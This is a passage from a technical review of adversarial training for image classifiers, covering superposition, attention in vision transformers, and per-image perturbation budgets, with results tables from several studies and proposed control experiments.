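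Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and try to reconstruct them. Half of the adversarial training loss came from inputs attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the input's length. When the features were equally sparse, adversarially trained networks had less superposition than ordinary ones. In a pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network.

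Nobody knows the true features of a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust ones more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild.

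*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) repeated the small-network experiment and found that adversarially trained networks have less superposition because they discard features. To find out which ones, Elimadi created data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest levels, ordinary training discarded none.

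The result agrees with the cut-off rule for weak features in the Gaussian model, but the experiment's design makes a different result unlikely. The attack's ℓ2 budget is about 1, five times the largest value a weak feature can take. Losing a weak feature also adds very little to the reconstruction error, because the error depends on the squared value. Elimadi chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training consistently discarded more features, and notes that reconstructing inputs is a different task from classifying images. Elimadi also tested only one relative attack size, so the experiment does not show how the number of discarded features changes as the budget grows.

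### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, did vary the budget, and found that adversarial training can also add features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and added up how strongly each of its features was active across the test images. Dividing by the total gives each feature a share pᵢ, and the number of effective features is

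F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. A layer with N neurons is in superposition when F is greater than N.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks with PGD at budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They varied the width of the networks and the number of classes in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They also trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. The table compares the number of effective features in these networks with the number in an ordinary network of the same design.

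| Setting | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Rise to as much as twice the ordinary number |
| Three classes | Rise at 0.1, fall below the ordinary number at 0.3 |
| Ten classes | Fall by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| Narrowest one-layer networks (8 units or filters) | Fall, whatever the number of classes |
| Widest one-layer networks (512 units or 64 filters) | Rise, even with ten classes |
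| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Fall by up to 50% in early layers, rise up to fourfold in deep layers |

The direction therefore depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it withstand attacks, while one without it has to drop some. When they cut the ResNet-18 networks to a quarter of their width, the rise in the deep layers disappeared.

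This may also explain why Gorton and Lewis found only reductions. Their small networks had to fit 100 features into 20 units, and their ResNet-18 networks had to distinguish a thousand ImageNet classes instead of ten.

The three-class result comes closest to the suspected pattern, in which a moderate budget helps and a large one does damage. Label conflict could contribute to the fall at 0.3, since people can see a different digit in about a quarter of MNIST images changed within that budget. Varying the number of classes does not separate the two explanations, because with fewer classes, the perturbation ball around an image also has fewer other classes to reach. But label conflict alone cannot explain why widening a network turned a fall into a rise over the same range of budgets, since widening changes neither the images nor the labels.

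Bereska and colleagues say they cannot explain the inverted U, the rise at 0.1 followed by the fall at 0.3. They also do not know why the gap between the counts on clean and attacked images is sometimes large and sometimes negligible, or why fully connected networks sometimes had fewer features with two classes than with three. Nor can they explain why the second layer lost the most features in convolutional networks, while the first layer did in fully connected ones.

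Bereska and colleagues summarised most results by fitting a straight line to the number of features at each budget, which cannot describe a rise followed by a fall. They also combined counts from clean images with counts from images attacked at each network's own training budget, so part of a trend can come from the stronger test attack. On CIFAR-10, budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 would be far above the usual 8/255, and a training attack with ten steps of 2/255 could not fully search the range of perturbations they allow.

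The counts depend on the autoencoder, which can split one feature into several or miss some. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the counts only to compare networks measured in the same way. They also acknowledge they have not shown whether changes in superposition cause changes in robustness.

### Attention in vision transformers

A network can also have enough capacity but fail to use it at a larger budget. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in a simplified vision transformer. Such a network cuts an image into patches and calculates attention weights, which determine how much each patch contributes to the answer.

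In their model, one patch contains a signal, which is one of two orthogonal vectors of equal length. Every other patch is Gaussian noise. The attack can change every patch by up to an ℓ2 budget ε. How training goes depends on the ratio of ε to the signal's length.

| Budget | Attention | Condition for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Below about (signal length)/log d_h | Concentrates on the signal | N · SNR² above a constant |
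| Above that, but below a constant fraction of the signal length | Stays almost equal across patches | N · SNR² above a constant divided by the target training loss |
| At least the signal length | No classifier succeeds | Robust error is at least 25% |

Here N is the number of training examples, d_h is the width of the attention layer, and SNR is the signal's length divided by the typical length of the noise in a patch. In the middle range of budgets, the attack cancels the updates that would train the network on which patches to attend to, so the network behaves like a linear classifier applied to the average patch. It can still learn, but it needs more data or a stronger signal. For a target training loss of 0.01, the condition is a hundred times stricter than at small budgets, apart from constants. Training also takes longer, in proportion to the number of patches.

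Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with synthetic examples, each made of two patches. At a budget of 2% of the signal's length, attention settled almost entirely on the signal. At 10%, attention stayed spread over both patches, but the training loss still fell to nearly zero. At 50%, the loss did not fall.

They compare the failure at 50% with the range in which no classifier can succeed, but that range begins at 100%. Two vectors at right angles are 1.41 signal lengths apart, so the balls around them do not meet until the budget reaches about 71%. At 50%, a classifier that used only the signal patch could still classify every input correctly. A network that gives both patches equal weight cannot, because the attack can change each patch by half the signal's length, and these changes together outweigh the signal. The failure at 50% therefore comes from the missing attention, not from label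 conflict.

The theory relies on many simplifications, including noise that is always at right angles to the signal, a fixed final layer, very small initial weights, and far more dimensions than examples. Photographs also differ from the theory's data because a real object covers several patches and its background often contains clues about its class. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with added noise. More training images reduced both clean and robust error, but the budgets were at most a tenth of the signal's length, so these experiments do not show whether attention fails on photographs at large budgets.

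### Whether fewer features means less meaning

Counting features does not show whether a network has kept the outline of the ship or the blue water around it. None of the three superposition studies had people judge whether the remaining features were recognisable, and Elimadi's features have no meaning beyond their size.

More features are not necessarily better either. Bereska and colleagues speculate that wide networks may replace shortcuts with richer features closer to the ones people use, but did not measure this. Their results do count against the idea that robust networks are easier to interpret simply because they have fewer features, since some have more.

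Increasing the amount of data or the width of the network at a fixed training budget would test this explanation. The transfer results of Salman and colleagues provide a rough test of network size. When the training budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255, the features of ResNet-18 became less useful for both CIFAR datasets, while those of the larger ResNet-50 stayed about as useful. Greater capacity seems to allow a larger budget before usefulness falls, although the two networks differ in more than size and 8/255 is a modest budget on CIFAR-10.

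For a full test, researchers would train CIFAR-10 networks at 24/255 from a warm start. If the square rule of Schmidt and colleagues held for photographs, raising the budget from 8/255 to 24/255 would require nine times as much data, or 450,000 images instead of 50,000. The researchers could train a narrow and a wide network on each amount of data, then ask people to identify the images each network produces for a class and measure how useful its features are for other tasks.

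If the concepts became more recognisable and more useful with more data or wider networks, the smaller datasets or networks were at least part of the cause. If nothing changed, the increase might have been too small. Concepts that became less recognisable in the wider networks would support the suspicion most, because a network with more capacity can learn more of the wrong labels that a large ball contains.

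## Budgets fitted to each image as a test of the explanations

If label conflict causes the loss of clean accuracy, shrinking only the balls that contain images of another class should restore most of it. This should reduce robustness only slightly, because the other balls keep their full size. Several training methods already set a separate budget for each image or treat some attacks within the ball differently. Their designers wanted better accuracy, but the results are also evidence about the cause.

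### Raising and lowering each image's budget

Balaji and colleagues designed instance-adaptive adversarial training in 2019 for cases like the bird and the deer. Their CIFAR training starts with 5 or 10 epochs at the usual budget of 8/255, because an untrained network mislabels almost every image and the per-image budgets would otherwise shrink immediately.

After that, the procedure attacks each image with a budget 1.9/255 larger than its current one. If the network still predicts the correct label, the larger budget becomes the target. Otherwise, the procedure repeats the attack at the current budget. The target is then the current budget if the network predicts correctly, and 1.9/255 less if it doesn't. The budget moves a tenth of the way to the target, so an image with a budget of 8/255 that the network classifies correctly at 9.9/255 gets a new budget of 8.19/255. The network then trains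 on the image attacked within this new budget, or on the unaltered image if it mislabels that image even without an attack.

The table compares this method with a fixed budget, under 1,000-step PGD attacks. The fixed budget and the test budget are both 8/255 for CIFAR and 16/255 for ImageNet. Each ImageNet attack targets a randomly chosen class.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed budget | Clean, adaptive | Robust, fixed budget | Robust, adaptive |
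|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.9% | 91.3% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1% | 63.9% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 62.7% | 35.8% | 22.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results match the prediction from label conflict. The paper also gives a clean accuracy of 90.7% for the WideResNet, a larger network, and that figure is still a clear gain. The ImageNet result fits less well. The network gained more than 5 points of accuracy at 8/255 but lost 13 at 16/255, so the method may have acted much like a smaller fixed budget on ImageNet.

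A smaller fixed budget does not explain the CIFAR results, because Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at every whole-number budget from 1/255 to 8/255, and the adaptive networks had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. The average adaptive budget rose to about 11/255. The features also became more useful by one measure, since the ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 73.7% to 78.8%, compared with 72.7% for an ordinary network.

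The ambiguous training images that turn into another class at 16/255 were among those with small budgets. This supports the label-conflict explanation, but the procedure doesn't use human judgement. It lowers a budget whenever the network fails, and a network can also fail because it has too little data or capacity. *CAT* (Customized Adversarial Training, 2020) uses a similar rule to stop raising an image's budget, on the grounds that the classifier then lacks the capacity to classify that image robustly.

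The rule can also raise an image's budget when it should lower it. If an attack redraws a 3 as a convincing 5 and the network still classifies it as a 3, the rule counts this as a success and raises the budget.

### Training at the distance to the boundary

Max-margin adversarial training, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses each image's own margin as its budget. For each image in a batch that the network labels correctly, the procedure runs a PGD attack and keeps only the direction of the change. It then uses bisection to find the point along that direction where the predicted label switches, and takes the distance to that point as an estimate of the margin.

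Training then lowers the loss at the boundary point, which moves the boundary away from the image. It also lowers the loss on the unaltered image, with half as much weight. Images whose margin already exceeds a chosen cap get no training at the boundary, and mislabelled images get only ordinary training.

Ding and colleagues tested each CIFAR-10 image with 320 PGD attacks, most generated against other networks, and counted the image as robust only if all the attacks failed.

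| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 | Accuracy at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| Fixed budget of 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Max-margin, cap of 20/255 | 86.6% | 46.9% | 16.6% | 3.3% |
| Max-margin, cap of 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |

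With a cap of 32/255, the max-margin network's clean accuracy is 15.5 points higher than that of the network trained at a fixed 16/255, and its accuracy under attacks of 16/255 is only 3.8 points lower. Training can therefore aim for very large margins and still give good clean accuracy, as long as it doesn't require those margins for every image.

Part of the benefit could come from easier optimisation, because each image's budget starts small and grows with its margin. At 24/255, gradually raising a budget shared by all images lifted clean accuracy from 10.9% to 58.4%, even though the budget still reached full size for every image. At 16/255, the same schedule lifted it only from 68.9% to 70.7%. Most of the max-margin gain over the network trained at 16/255 must therefore come from something else, such as the extra training on unaltered images or the smaller budgets for difficult ones.

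In the ℓ2 experiment, max-margin training with a cap of 3 also left only 20.4% of the sampled training images with a margin below 0.05, compared with 37.8% for training with a fixed budget. Many of the images that fixed-budget training failed on were therefore learnable with a smaller budget. But the method gives an image a small budget because it lies near the network's decision boundary, and that boundary can be in the wrong place.

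### Budgets set by a second classifier

Yang and Xu (*One Size Does NOT Fit All*, 2022) tried to avoid this dependence on the robust network's boundary. Their data-adaptive adversarial training adds a calibration network, a second classifier that learns only from unaltered images. This second network takes the main network's internal features as input, so the two are not fully independent.

After each attack, the calibration network classifies the attacked image. The procedure measures how far the attack has gone by

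s = (highest class probability) − (probability of the correct class)

and sets the next budget to

new budget = the smaller of 8/255 and (ρ/s) × old budget

where ρ is the overshoot that the designer allows. For example, if the calibration network gives "deer" 50% and the correct answer "bird" 10%, s is 0.4. With ρ at 0.2, the budget falls from 8/255 to 4/255. Yang and Xu raised ρ from 0.05 to 0.3 during training, so the procedure tolerated stronger attacks towards the end.

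On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 84.7% to 88.3%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at about 8/255 rose from 43.7% to 44.3%. On SVHN, both rose by about one point. Combining the method with TRADES raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6.

No budget here can exceed the usual one, so the average budget falls. Yang and Xu also tried a cap 25% higher. Clean accuracy was then 86.9%, still above the fixed-budget network's, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 48.9% to 51.7%. Evidently, some images could be trained with a larger budget.

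The calibration network is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. It was not trained on attacked images, so small changes can make it misclassify an image. A shrunken ball therefore does not show that the original ball contained images of another class.

### Changing the target instead of the radius

Addepalli and colleagues kept the large perturbation budget and changed what the network learns from the images within it. Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, aims to train CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 16/255. The "oracle" is the person whose label should count.

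The budget stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then rises steadily to 16/255. Until the budget reaches 12/255, training pulls the network's output on the attacked image towards its output on the original, as in TRADES. After that, training alternates between two kinds of attack.

One is an ordinary PGD attack, which can change what a person sees. The procedure also generates a stronger version of this attack, with a budget of at least 16/255. The target for the attacked image mixes the network's outputs on the original and on the stronger version, and the weight on the original falls from 100% to 80%. Suppose the network gives an unaltered frog 90% "frog" and 5% "deer", and the strongly attacked frog 20% "frog" and 70% "deer". At the final weights, the target is 76% "frog" and 18% "deer", which lets the network give "deer" a higher probability than it gave for the unaltered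 frog.

The other attack searches for a change that fools the network but leaves the image looking the same. It raises the loss while keeping down LPIPS, a distance between two images based on a network's internal features. For this attack, the target is the output on the original image.

A ResNet-18 trained with budgets fitted to each image had about the same clean accuracy as one trained with a strong fixed-budget method that also perturbs the network's weights (80.2% against 80.5%). Its accuracy under AutoAttack was higher, at 50.9% against 49.9% for a budget of 8/255 and 22.1% against 19.2% for 16/255. The advantage was greater on high-contrast images, which tend to keep their class under a large attack, as the label-conflict explanation predicts.

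Addepalli and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, which makes their study the most informative of the four. The table gives accuracy under GAMA, a strong PGD-type attack with 100 steps.

| Training up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, one kind of attack | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| Rising budget, one kind of attack | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% |
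| Rising budget, two kinds of attack | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |

The full method adds 8.6 points of clean accuracy, 5.5 of which come from the rising budget alone. Treating the two kinds of attack differently adds the other 3.1 points but lowers accuracy at 16/255 by 2.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the rising budget accounts for 6.8 of the 9.3 points gained.

Those 5.5 points are not clear evidence for the optimisation explanation, however, because the schedule also exposes the network to fewer attacks large enough to create a label conflict. The budget averages 8.5/255 over training and exceeds 12/255 only in the last quarter. The remaining 3.1 points are more specific evidence for label conflict, although the method uses the network's own predictions in place of a person's.

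### Protecting the salient parts of an image

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, set the budget separately for each pixel. During training, the attack cannot change the pixels that matter most for recognising the object, so it is unlikely to turn a bird into a deer, for example. The test attacks can change any pixel.

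People had already outlined the birds in CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. For the CIFAR datasets, Redgrave and Czajka used an adversarially trained network to choose which pixels to protect. They protected the smallest set of pixel values that made up half the total size of the network's gradient.

They also tested PART, an earlier method that does nearly the opposite. It lowers the budget in unimportant regions and keeps the full budget on the object. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

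| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, fixed budget | 74.4% | 28.4% |
| ResNet-18, salient pixels protected | 82.3% | 35.1% |
| ResNet-18, PART | 80.0% | 34.9% |
| WideResNet-34, fixed budget | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| WideResNet-34, salient pixels protected | 86.1% | 36.5% |
| WideResNet-34, PART | 78.5% | 33.8% |

On the ResNet-18, protecting the object and protecting the background gave similar gains, which suggests that weakening the attack helped regardless of which region was protected. The fixed-budget baseline was also poor, about 10 points below Yang and Xu's in clean accuracy and 15 points below in robust accuracy. On the stronger WideResNet baseline, protecting salient pixels raised clean accuracy by about 2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 9 points.

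The bird photographs better support the idea of protecting what people look at. With the human outlines, a ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 34.6% to 52.3%, and its robust accuracy stayed about the same, at 5.0% compared with 4.6%. With the pixels chosen by a network, clean accuracy rose further, to 57.2%, but robust accuracy fell to 1.6%. Some of those pixels lay outside the bird, such as on a hummingbird feeder.

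Redgrave and Czajka also asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been altered. People nearly always missed the smallest changes, of 1/255, but detected most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% of those at 8/255. Each participant saw the same ten photographs at five strengths, including zero, which may have made the changes easier to spot. Noticing an alteration is also very different from seeing another species, so these rates are weak evidence of how often labels conflict.

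### Similar gains without smaller balls

Some methods recover clean accuracy without changing any image's perturbation budget. One of them, friendly adversarial training, stops each attack soon after the network begins to misclassify the image. In Addepalli and colleagues' comparison at a fixed budget of 16/255, it reached 75.3% clean accuracy, about 10 points more than PGD training, but its accuracy under the GAMA attack at 16/255 was about 4 points lower. In Yang and Xu's experiments, it matched the 88.3% clean accuracy of data-adaptive training and came within about a point of it under AutoAttack. Its attacked images still used the full budget, so the changes were as large as before but less harmful.

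A 2026 comparison of fast training methods shows a smaller effect of this kind. With the budget fixed at 16/255, the method introduced in *SORA*, which adapts the size of the attack step, had 67.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 6 points more than N-FGSM. Its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was about 2 points lower than N-FGSM's.

These results make a gain in clean accuracy weaker evidence of label conflict. Label conflict could still play a part, because an attack that stops early is also less likely to turn the image into a recognizable deer.

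### The missing control

None of the comparisons above includes a control that shrinks perturbation balls at random until their average size matches the method's. Without this control, nobody can tell whether a method works because it picks the right images or because it makes the task easier overall. Instance-adaptive training needs a different version, since its average budget went up. Researchers could shuffle its final budgets among the training images, which keeps both the average and the spread.

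Yi, Lai and Li (2024), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, come closest to such a test. They treat realistic images as a thin curved surface within the space of all possible images, and measure how much of each attack runs along that surface. They keep the full budget for the half of the images whose attacks run most along the surface, and set it to zero for the other half. On CIFAR-10 with a full budget of 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.9% to 36.6%, even though it halved the average budget.

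To check the rule, Yi and colleagues reversed it on synthetic data, points on a hemisphere placed in 100 to 400 dimensions. Both versions gave the same number of examples a zero budget. The original rule had higher clean and robust accuracy in all 18 settings. In one of the hardest, its clean accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 70.5% for the reversed rule. So it matters which examples get the smaller budgets, at least on this data. A comparison with a random rule would help show whether the original rule helps or the reversed rule does harm.

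The rule's choice of examples also fits poorly with the label-conflict explanation. A change that turns a bird into a convincing deer should stay close to the surface of realistic images, and the rule keeps such attacks. It removes attacks that lead away from that surface, and those are less likely to show another class. The rule's gain on CIFAR-10 therefore probably has a cause other than label conflict.

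Newer methods still combine several changes. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) sets each image's budget by how confident the network is about that image compared with the rest of the batch. It also softens the training labels, so we can't tell which change caused any gain.

If randomly shuffling the budgets among images removed the gain, the match between images and budgets would matter, but it would be unclear why, because images with small budgets may be hard to learn as well as close to another class. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing people attacked training images, as Bartoldson and colleagues did with test images. They could then train one network with smaller budgets only for the images where people saw another class. A second network would have smaller budgets for the same number of images, all just as hard for the network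 to learn but still labelled correctly by people. The first network should recover more clean accuracy if label conflict caused the loss, while both should recover about the same amount if the cause was a shortage of data or capacity.
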